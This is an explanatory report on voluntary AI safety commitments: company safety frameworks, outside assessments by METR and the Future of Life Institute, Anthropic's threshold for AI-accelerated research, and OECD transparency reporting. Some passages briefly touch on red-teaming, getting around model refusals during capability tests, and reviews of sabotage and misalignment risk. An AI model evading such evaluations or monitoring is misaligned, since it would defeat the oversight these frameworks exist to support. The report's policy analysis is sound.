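A framework usually works in four steps. The company first sets a *capability threshold* for a risk, such as biological weapons. OpenAI's framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), has two such thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with some technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

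The company then runs *evaluations* to measure what a model can do. It might compare the model's answers with those of biologists, or run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model and others without it. Testers should try to bring out the model's full abilities, because a model that refuses during a test may still help someone who gets around its refusals.

If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies *safeguards*, such as stronger security for the model weights, filters on what users can ask, and limits on who gets access. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its "High" threshold, and during development for those that reach "Critical".

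Finally, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and the frameworks tend to be weak on this point. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. At xAI it found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, and without one the threshold has no practical effect.

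In December 2025, METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then:

| Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 | Missing at |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Evaluations that bring out full capability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
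| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all seven elements METR looked for. They were also the only ones with conditions for halting both development and deployment, though all twenty signatories had promised them. The count is slightly too strict on thresholds, because the Seoul text lets companies define them by estimated risk or context as well as by capability. It is lenient on quality, because METR recorded only whether each element was present.

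The frameworks also differ in which dangers they cover. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all had thresholds for AI that automates AI research, while Meta and G42 covered only cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Cohere's framework dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are real harms but not the catastrophic risks that the governments in Seoul had in mind.

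### Who published

A month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed frameworks from twelve companies, ten of the original sixteen and two that joined later, Magic and Nvidia. xAI's was only a draft. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's framework for on-device AI as full frameworks. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

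In December 2025 METR still listed the same twelve and the same six. OpenAI's framework was no longer labelled "beta", and xAI's was no longer labelled "draft". So the deadline seems to have prompted companies that were ready to publish, but the embarrassment of missing it did not lead any others to publish in the following ten months.

At least two of the six had still not published a full framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, reported that Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had published none. It told Mistral to publish a full one and gave the company an F for that part of the assessment. The institute did not assess the other four.

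In February 2025 The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, released its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which judged the companies on each part of the promise, not only on whether they had published a document. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed at least one part. It also found that many, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, addressed serious risks that experts had warned about, such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

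Meta's and Google's safety frameworks weaken their commitments with exceptions that the Seoul text does not contain. Meta promised to secure its riskiest models only as far as this was "commercially practicable". Google described some of its measures as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to write safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when they signed, but the other seven first-round signatories that published one did so afterwards, several of them within days of the deadline. It seems unlikely that all seven would have written one by then without the commitments. This is better evidence of an effect than there is for the White House commitments. But the effect is only on whether companies wrote a framework, and some signatories,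 including Zhipu and Mistral, did not publish one.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. METR's index cites a Carnegie Endowment analysis of how these commitments mirror the Seoul text. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks by mid-2026. They are subject to binding Chinese rules, however, so the lack of a published framework does not mean they are unsupervised.

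Governments did little to follow up on the Seoul commitments. The Paris summit was the deadline, but a civil society tracker checked which companies had met it, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made new voluntary commitments to share data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Neither summit set up a body to check the frameworks.

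### How outsiders graded the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria to find out what each one commits its company to do (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The researchers point out that new legislation increasingly relies on these frameworks, so a vague one could weaken a law as well as a company's voluntary commitment.

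The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for one part of its AI Safety Index, but had its own panel do the grading. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Staff collected public documents, press reports and test results, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the six results.

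| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Overall, December 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not assessed | F |

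OpenAI's fall from C+ to C should be given little weight, because its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much larger and probably reflects a real difference between them. All three had a safety framework before the Seoul summit.

The overall grade is a poor measure of whether companies kept their Seoul promises, because it also covers military contracts, user privacy and whistleblowing policies. It also depends on whether companies completed the institute's own survey and endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The grade for safety frameworks is more relevant, but Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- there without having published a framework. The institute says these ratings largely reflect Chinese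 regulation.

Like the White House scores, these grades are based mainly on what companies publish, and the institute concedes it has to assume official reports are truthful. It left out the protection of model weights because companies disclose so little about it.

### Releases without a safety report

Four leading developers had already agreed at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

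In Seoul, companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but set no deadline. Leading developers usually publish a system card on the day they release a model, but in 2025 three of them each released a model without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March as an experimental release and published the model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

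It would be hard to show that any of these broke the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline and cover only frontier models. But a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the model. If a company can call a release experimental, or decide for itself that a model is not at the frontier, it can choose when the commitments apply.

A safety report can be published on time and still miss a failure. The public learned of an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, because the company chose to disclose it in August 2026. The gap affected Anthropic's protection against known chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, reports that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its past risk assessment as a result.

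There is also evidence of restraint. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities by itself, and the company did not at first offer it to the general public. It released a version with safeguards, Fable 5, in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute describes Mythos as a model its own developer considered too consequential to release without strong restrictions. The Seoul commitments call for this kind of decision, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it was due to Anthropic's safety framework rather than commercial or legal caution.

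### What companies changed in 2025 and 2026

Companies can also comply with a framework by rewriting it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and November 2026, five of them from February 2026 or later. Anthropic wrote the first versions for much weaker models, and the science of testing has advanced since then. Frequent revision therefore isn't suspicious in itself, but it matters whether the changes strengthen or weaken the commitments.

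Some changes made the frameworks stricter. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Meta added provisions on losing control of AI, and Anthropic committed to third-party audits. The institute notes that companies published these fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so the law may have prompted the improvements as much as the Seoul commitments did.

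However, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their central promise, to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 revision lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

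The companies' main reason is competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful developers, and the pause may have made nobody safer. Anthropic now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On the commercial side, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as arguing that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research.

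The argument about competition is serious, but the companies could equally have made it in May 2024, when they promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. They attached no condition about rivals. If anything, promising together partly addressed the problem, since most of their rivals were signing too. The clause that lets approaches evolve does not really support their case either, because it covers how a company meets the commitments, and a conditional pledge to stop is a different commitment.

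By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None defined what would trigger a pause or who would judge.

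### A worked example: Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The most closely documented test of a framework so far concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that models could do so much of the work of building their successors that capabilities improve faster than people can test and control them. Several companies have a threshold for this, but outsiders have been able to follow only Anthropic's from the wording of the policy to the company's decision.

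*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think it is close to having such a model.

The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at baseline. Anthropic compares the pace with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because it does not necessarily double progress. The company has reached the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

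The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, shows that the company had revised this threshold since its previous risk report, from February. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026 METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

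In its August report, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its tests to measure. In the published version, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold.

METR also saw a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

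The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading because readers would not have guessed that the company was so close to its own threshold. METR judged that the statement understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

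On the same day, METR published a broader assessment based on unusually deep access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

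METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

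These numbers are extremely close to the threshold. They do not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, partly because METR's baseline covers about eighteen months, while the policy also compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has made without much help from AI. People who know the evidence well interpret it differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

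Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes forecasts for future models.

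Anthropic's stated reason was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable safety argument, and the Seoul text allows companies to withhold sensitive details from the public and share them with trusted outsiders instead. But a company would also want to withhold such information for purely commercial reasons. Anthropic does not always use its powers. It could have vetoed or redacted METR's October review of a different part of the August report, on misaligned models, but it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

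**The statement of 10 November.** Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it disclosed its position on the threshold in its prospectus, which it revised twice in about two weeks:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
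| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last version also dropped a sentence saying the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since the system card assesses only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus also takes account of models that Anthropic has yet to build.

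Two days later Zinner could not find a separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Notice that a company has reached one of its own danger thresholds is arguably the most important thing a safety framework can produce, and Anthropic gave this one in a document for investors, who can sue over misleading statements. The public might not have heard as soon if Anthropic had not been selling shares.

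Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR read the private report. Without that access, nobody outside the company could have known that the public report understated the acceleration, and a researcher scoring published documents would probably have given Anthropic full marks. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted outside review, joining Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study.

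The next steps under Anthropic's policy include recording critical AI development work and using AI to watch for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models are aligned, and further risk reports with outside review. Zinner's account of these plans does not include a pause. In the prospectus, Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. It does not specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

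## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD's reporting system

The G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, wrote a code of conduct for AI developers, then had the OECD draw up a questionnaire about it for companies to answer in public. The White House and the governments in Seoul had not given companies a standard way to report on their promises.

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023, and their digital ministers adopted its main texts that December. The guiding principles are for all AI actors and cover the design, development, deployment and use of advanced AI systems. The code of conduct is more detailed and is meant for developers. Both are voluntary. In the code, the G7 calls on developers to:

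1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including by red-teaming
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release
3. report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and on appropriate and inappropriate uses
4. share information and report incidents
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing AI risks
6. invest in security, including protection against insiders
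7. help users identify AI-generated content, where technically feasible
8. prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks
9. prioritise AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges
10. support international technical standards
11. control the data that goes into their systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property

Much of this repeats the White House commitments. The main additions are the actions on risk policies, technical standards and data.

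### From an action to an answer

In March 2024 the G7 ministers agreed, in their Trento Declaration, to find a way of monitoring whether organisations applied the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven areas:

| Area | Questions | Actions of the code it covers |
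|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Managing risks and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Authentication and provenance of content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

The seven areas overlap, so a reader can't easily tell whether a company has carried out a particular action. Technical standards, for example, come up in five of them.

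The OECD turns the first action, on identifying and reducing risks, into several questions. In one, it asks companies to describe how they test a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a central AI Red Team, set up in 2018 and independent of the product teams, that tests products the company considers high-risk. The teams that build other products do their own red-teaming, which Microsoft reviews before launch. The company also uses software to generate variations on attacks that people have devised, and AI models to score the results.

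Microsoft's account explains fairly well how the company organises its testing, but includes almost nothing about what the tests found. The only measurements it gives are for PyRIT, a red-teaming tool that Microsoft released to the public. PyRIT had more than 2,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and developers had copied it more than 200 times. Microsoft does not say how many models its red team tested, how often it found a serious problem, or whether any product failed the review.

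Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence directing readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. Anthropic answered 32 of the 39 questions only by referring readers to other pages. The hub appears to be the web page that impressed the researchers who scored the White House commitments, so the short answers do not mean that Anthropic disclosed little. But Anthropic can edit the hub at any time, so someone who follows the link a year later may not see what it said in April 2025.

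On some subjects the questionnaire is better than scoring by outsiders, because the OECD asks companies directly. For example, it asks whether they have a programme to detect insider threats and how they limit access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", a phrase from the White House commitments. The OECD's rules require companies to answer every question, but in practice they can answer with a link or "not applicable".

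### Who reported in the first round

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. It had 24 by late November, and the Indian technology company Infosys filed the 25th at the end of December.

The most detailed study of the first round is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit. It covers the 24 reports available in November 2025. Nine were from Japan, whose government had started the process, and seven were from the United States. Eighteen of the reporting organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported, as had several telecommunications companies and a South Korean preparatory school.

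Seventeen organisations had joined a task force to help develop the reporting system, but fewer than half of them filed a report in this period. Bogen and colleagues conclude that the incentives to report need to be stronger, and suggest that governments and large customers could take reports into account when they choose suppliers.

Other companies could not report because the OECD accepts reports only from organisations based in its member countries, in countries that adhere to its Recommendation on AI, or in members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. This rule excludes Chinese developers and companies from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima Process. One of the 13 is the United Arab Emirates, home of the Seoul signatories G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

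### What the reports contained

A report's length is a poor guide to how much the company disclosed about its safety work. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and Microsoft's was the longest, according to the page counts in Bogen and colleagues' appendix. The second longest, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian digital services provider that marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

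The reports are hard to compare because companies could choose what to write about. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. About a third used many links, and some companies gave links instead of answers.

Bogen and colleagues found that companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely included figures such as error rates or test scores, which would have helped readers judge the quality of the work. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. For instance, Microsoft begins one passage with "Looking ahead, we are integrating more advanced adversarial techniques", which could describe work in progress or an intention.

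The reports are weak evidence that companies follow the code. If a company writes that its policy is to test systems before release, readers can't tell whether it tested all of last year's releases or will start with next year's.

The answers were vague partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer with a yes and a few general remarks. When asked about privacy, companies tended to say they had policies without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data. Their answers about who was responsible for managing risks were even vaguer.

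The study also found that some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have. They relied on their own system cards, safety frameworks and other documents, and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. These companies already publish a lot and may have seen little point in repeating it, but readers are left with the same documents that outside scorers were already using.

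The OECD was more positive. Its analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, came out in September 2025. In the press release, the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", and pointed to increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating risks, such as adversarial testing. The OECD relied on what companies had written about themselves and had not checked any of it, so it would have been more accurate to write that developers reported taking these steps.

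### Why companies take part

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, mostly Japanese companies but also four American ones, and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* presents the results and describes five audiences that companies had in mind. These included policymakers and international bodies such as the OECD and the G7, where companies wanted to be visible in discussions of AI governance. Companies wrote for different readers, which helps to explain why their reports are so uneven.

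Reporting can also be useful inside a company. To answer 39 questions about security, privacy, research and governance, someone has to collect information from departments that may rarely talk to each other. They may discover that two teams define a serious incident differently, or that nobody is responsible for following one up. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations could use reporting to clarify responsibilities, find gaps and agree on a common language. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) includes a tool for this purpose that staff can pass from one department to the next.

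Companies also have commercial reasons to report. Salesforce, which sells business software, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that a common report can reduce the fragmentation of AI governance. A hospital choosing between two suppliers could in principle use their reports to compare how each handles incidents, though the first round's answers would have made this difficult.

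It is much less clear whether reporting led companies to behave differently. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people and asked those whose organisations had filed a report whether completing it had helped to change internal policies, but did not include the answers in their findings. Those answers would have been the most direct evidence available of an added effect, although companies might exaggerate it.

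Another limit is that the survey team recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the respondents don't represent the industry. Researchers were the largest group among them. About half of the respondents knew of the reporting system but not in detail, and awareness is presumably lower among companies in general. The survey team also interviewed people who had helped design the system, civil society groups, and major developers and deployers.

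Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and co-author Joshua Meltzer had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. The findings are nonetheless fairly critical of large developers.

### Nobody checks the answers

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check, for example, whether a company has the independent team that it says red-teams all of its high-risk products.

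The company must attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD may ask for non-public supporting information. A company that completes a report and commits to the code appears under the "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's website. The OECD can remove the company if its answers prove inaccurate or its conduct is inconsistent with them. But the rules do not provide for anyone to investigate, so a company would probably lose its listing only if a journalist, a whistleblower or a court exposed the problem first.

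There is a reasonable argument for leaving the answers unchecked. Reporting is voluntary, and companies that expect an inspection may decide not to report. Some interviewees in Tokyo objected even to a proposal to rank or score the reports. The University of Tokyo's handbook tells companies to aim for honesty about their current situation rather than "perfect compliance", and a company may find it easier to admit a weakness if it won't lose points for it.

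The first reports weaken this argument because they were not very candid. The OECD's choice not to verify reports led to wide participation, but companies wrote at length about their procedures and much less about their results, so readers can't tell where the procedures fell short.

An unverified report still has some value, because it puts a company's claims on the record for others to check. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it publishes a system card or an addendum with every model release, which anyone can compare with its actual releases. However, outsiders can't check Microsoft's statement that its AI Red Team is independent of the product teams.

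Bogen and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies would state which parts of their report an outside auditor had reviewed, when, and what the auditor found. A company could still report without an audit, but readers would know which claims had not been independently checked. This seems a modest request, especially for large developers that already commission outside reviews.

### What version 2.0 changed

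The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft was on the task force that developed the questionnaire.

Organisations now state whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers, and can concentrate on the questions for their role. The OECD (2026) also simplified the form for small and medium-sized companies, added questions on AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, and linked the form to its catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. The OECD explained in November 2026 that several questions combine tick-boxes with space for an explanation. This addresses some of the complaints about the first round, because ticked boxes are easier to count than written answers.

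The results on agents show the benefit. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published in December 2026, examined the first 31 reports under the new version. Twenty-six of the organisations built or deployed agents. Of these, 20 reported specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 described how they dealt with agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

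That last figure is useful because an agent's risks depend heavily on what it can reach. A model that is harmless in a chat window could delete a customer's files if given access to them. But the figure counts only organizations that described such an assessment, and nobody has confirmed that they do it well. Version 2.0 makes the answers easier to compare but no more reliable. The OECD says on its website that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before it publishes them.

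Companies that have to comply with European law can reuse much of the same material. The French non-profit CeSIA compared the new questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partially with the rules. The overlap makes reporting less work, but it also means that a good answer may describe something the company had to do anyway.

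### Pledges and reports in 2026

When version 2.0 launched, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, and the OECD encouraged them to do so by 1 September to be included in its next review. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September and published them all on 2 October. Four more followed in November, bringing the total to 35.

However, many of these reports came from organisations that had not pledged. At the end of November, the OECD's register contained reports from only about 20 of the roughly 55 organisations that had. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were among those that had not reported. The pledge had no firm deadline, and the OECD now plans to include reports submitted by 15 January 2027 in its analysis, so it is too early to call this a broken promise. Still, completing a questionnaire that nobody assesses is a very easy commitment to keep, and most of the organisations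 that pledged had not done so after six months.

Anthropic was not on the published list of pledges but filed again anyway. Google appears to have done so too. The position of some of the best-known developers was as follows:

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report under version 2.0 by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 23 pages | No |
| Anthropic | 10 pages | Yes |
| Cohere | None | Yes |
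| Google | 28 pages | Apparently yes |
| Meta | None | No |
| Microsoft | 60 pages | Yes |
| Mistral | None | No |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Yes |
| xAI | None | No |

Nine of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments have not filed a report in either round. They include Apple, IBM, Meta and Nvidia, all of which are based in the United States and could have filed.

Political encouragement seems to increase participation. No French organisation reported in the first round. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, ten did, more than from any other country. Most are not well-known AI developers, though they include RATP, which runs the Paris metro. If governments can bring in new participants this way, the reporting system has probably had some effect on what organisations disclose. It may be harder to keep them reporting once the presidency passes to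 another country.

Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round had filed again by the end of November. The OECD's rules require a report at least every twelve months. None of the organisations that reported in April 2025 met that deadline, though the OECD was replacing the questionnaire when their next reports were due. The OECD may remove late reporters from the HAIP Brand page. SoftBank and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks had not filed since April 2025, and their old reports were still in the register nineteen months later.

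## What developers disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they tell the public about their main model. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions of the index, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. They ask 100 narrow questions and decide whether each answer is good enough, whereas the OECD lets companies describe their practices largely in their own words.

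The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Much of this rise and fall came from changes the researchers made to their methods with each new edition, rather than from developers disclosing more and then less.

### How the index works

Each question is an indicator worth one point. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, sort them into three groups:

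- 34 on how the company built the model, including its training data, computing power, energy use and cost
- 30 on the model itself, including what it can do, its risks, and how the company tested and released it
- 36 on what happens after release, including who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles incidents

The questions cover far more than the OECD's transparency principle. Governments did not call on companies to publish their energy use or organisation charts, so a score of 40 does not mean that a company follows 40% of the principle. Companies have not promised to answer these questions either. The scores are useful because they show what developers disclose when someone asks for specifics but cannot compel an answer.

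In spring 2025 the researchers asked 23 developers to file a report on their flagship model. Seven agreed and had four to six weeks to answer 100 questions. The researchers wrote reports for six others, using the companies' websites, technical papers, code repositories and system cards. Seven more declined, including Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft, although Microsoft had just filed the longest report under the OECD's system.

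Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, more often than the scorers of the White House commitments. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores. On average, companies clarified or corrected 19 answers and their scores rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

A company that files its own report has an advantage because it can earn points for information it first publishes there. When a company does not file, the researchers can use only what is already public. Companies that filed averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those that did not.

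Some of this gap probably reflects a real difference in openness, since secretive companies have less reason to file. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators where the evidence had to be public anyway, such as terms of use and downloadable weights. Companies that filed satisfied an average of 4.6 of the six, compared with 3.5 for the others.

The researchers also had an AI agent search for information about the six companies that had not filed. On average, the agent found relevant material that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the team had found on eight. The final reports used both sets of findings, but some companies may still have scored zero on an indicator because both searches missed the information.

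### Scoring one question

One indicator covers how a developer acquires its training data. To earn the point, the developer must say which of seven methods it uses: existing public datasets, web crawling, data from its own products, licensed data, new data from human workers, AI-generated data, or something else.

IBM replied that it used four of these: public datasets, crawling, licensing and AI-generated data. That was enough for the point, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the index.)

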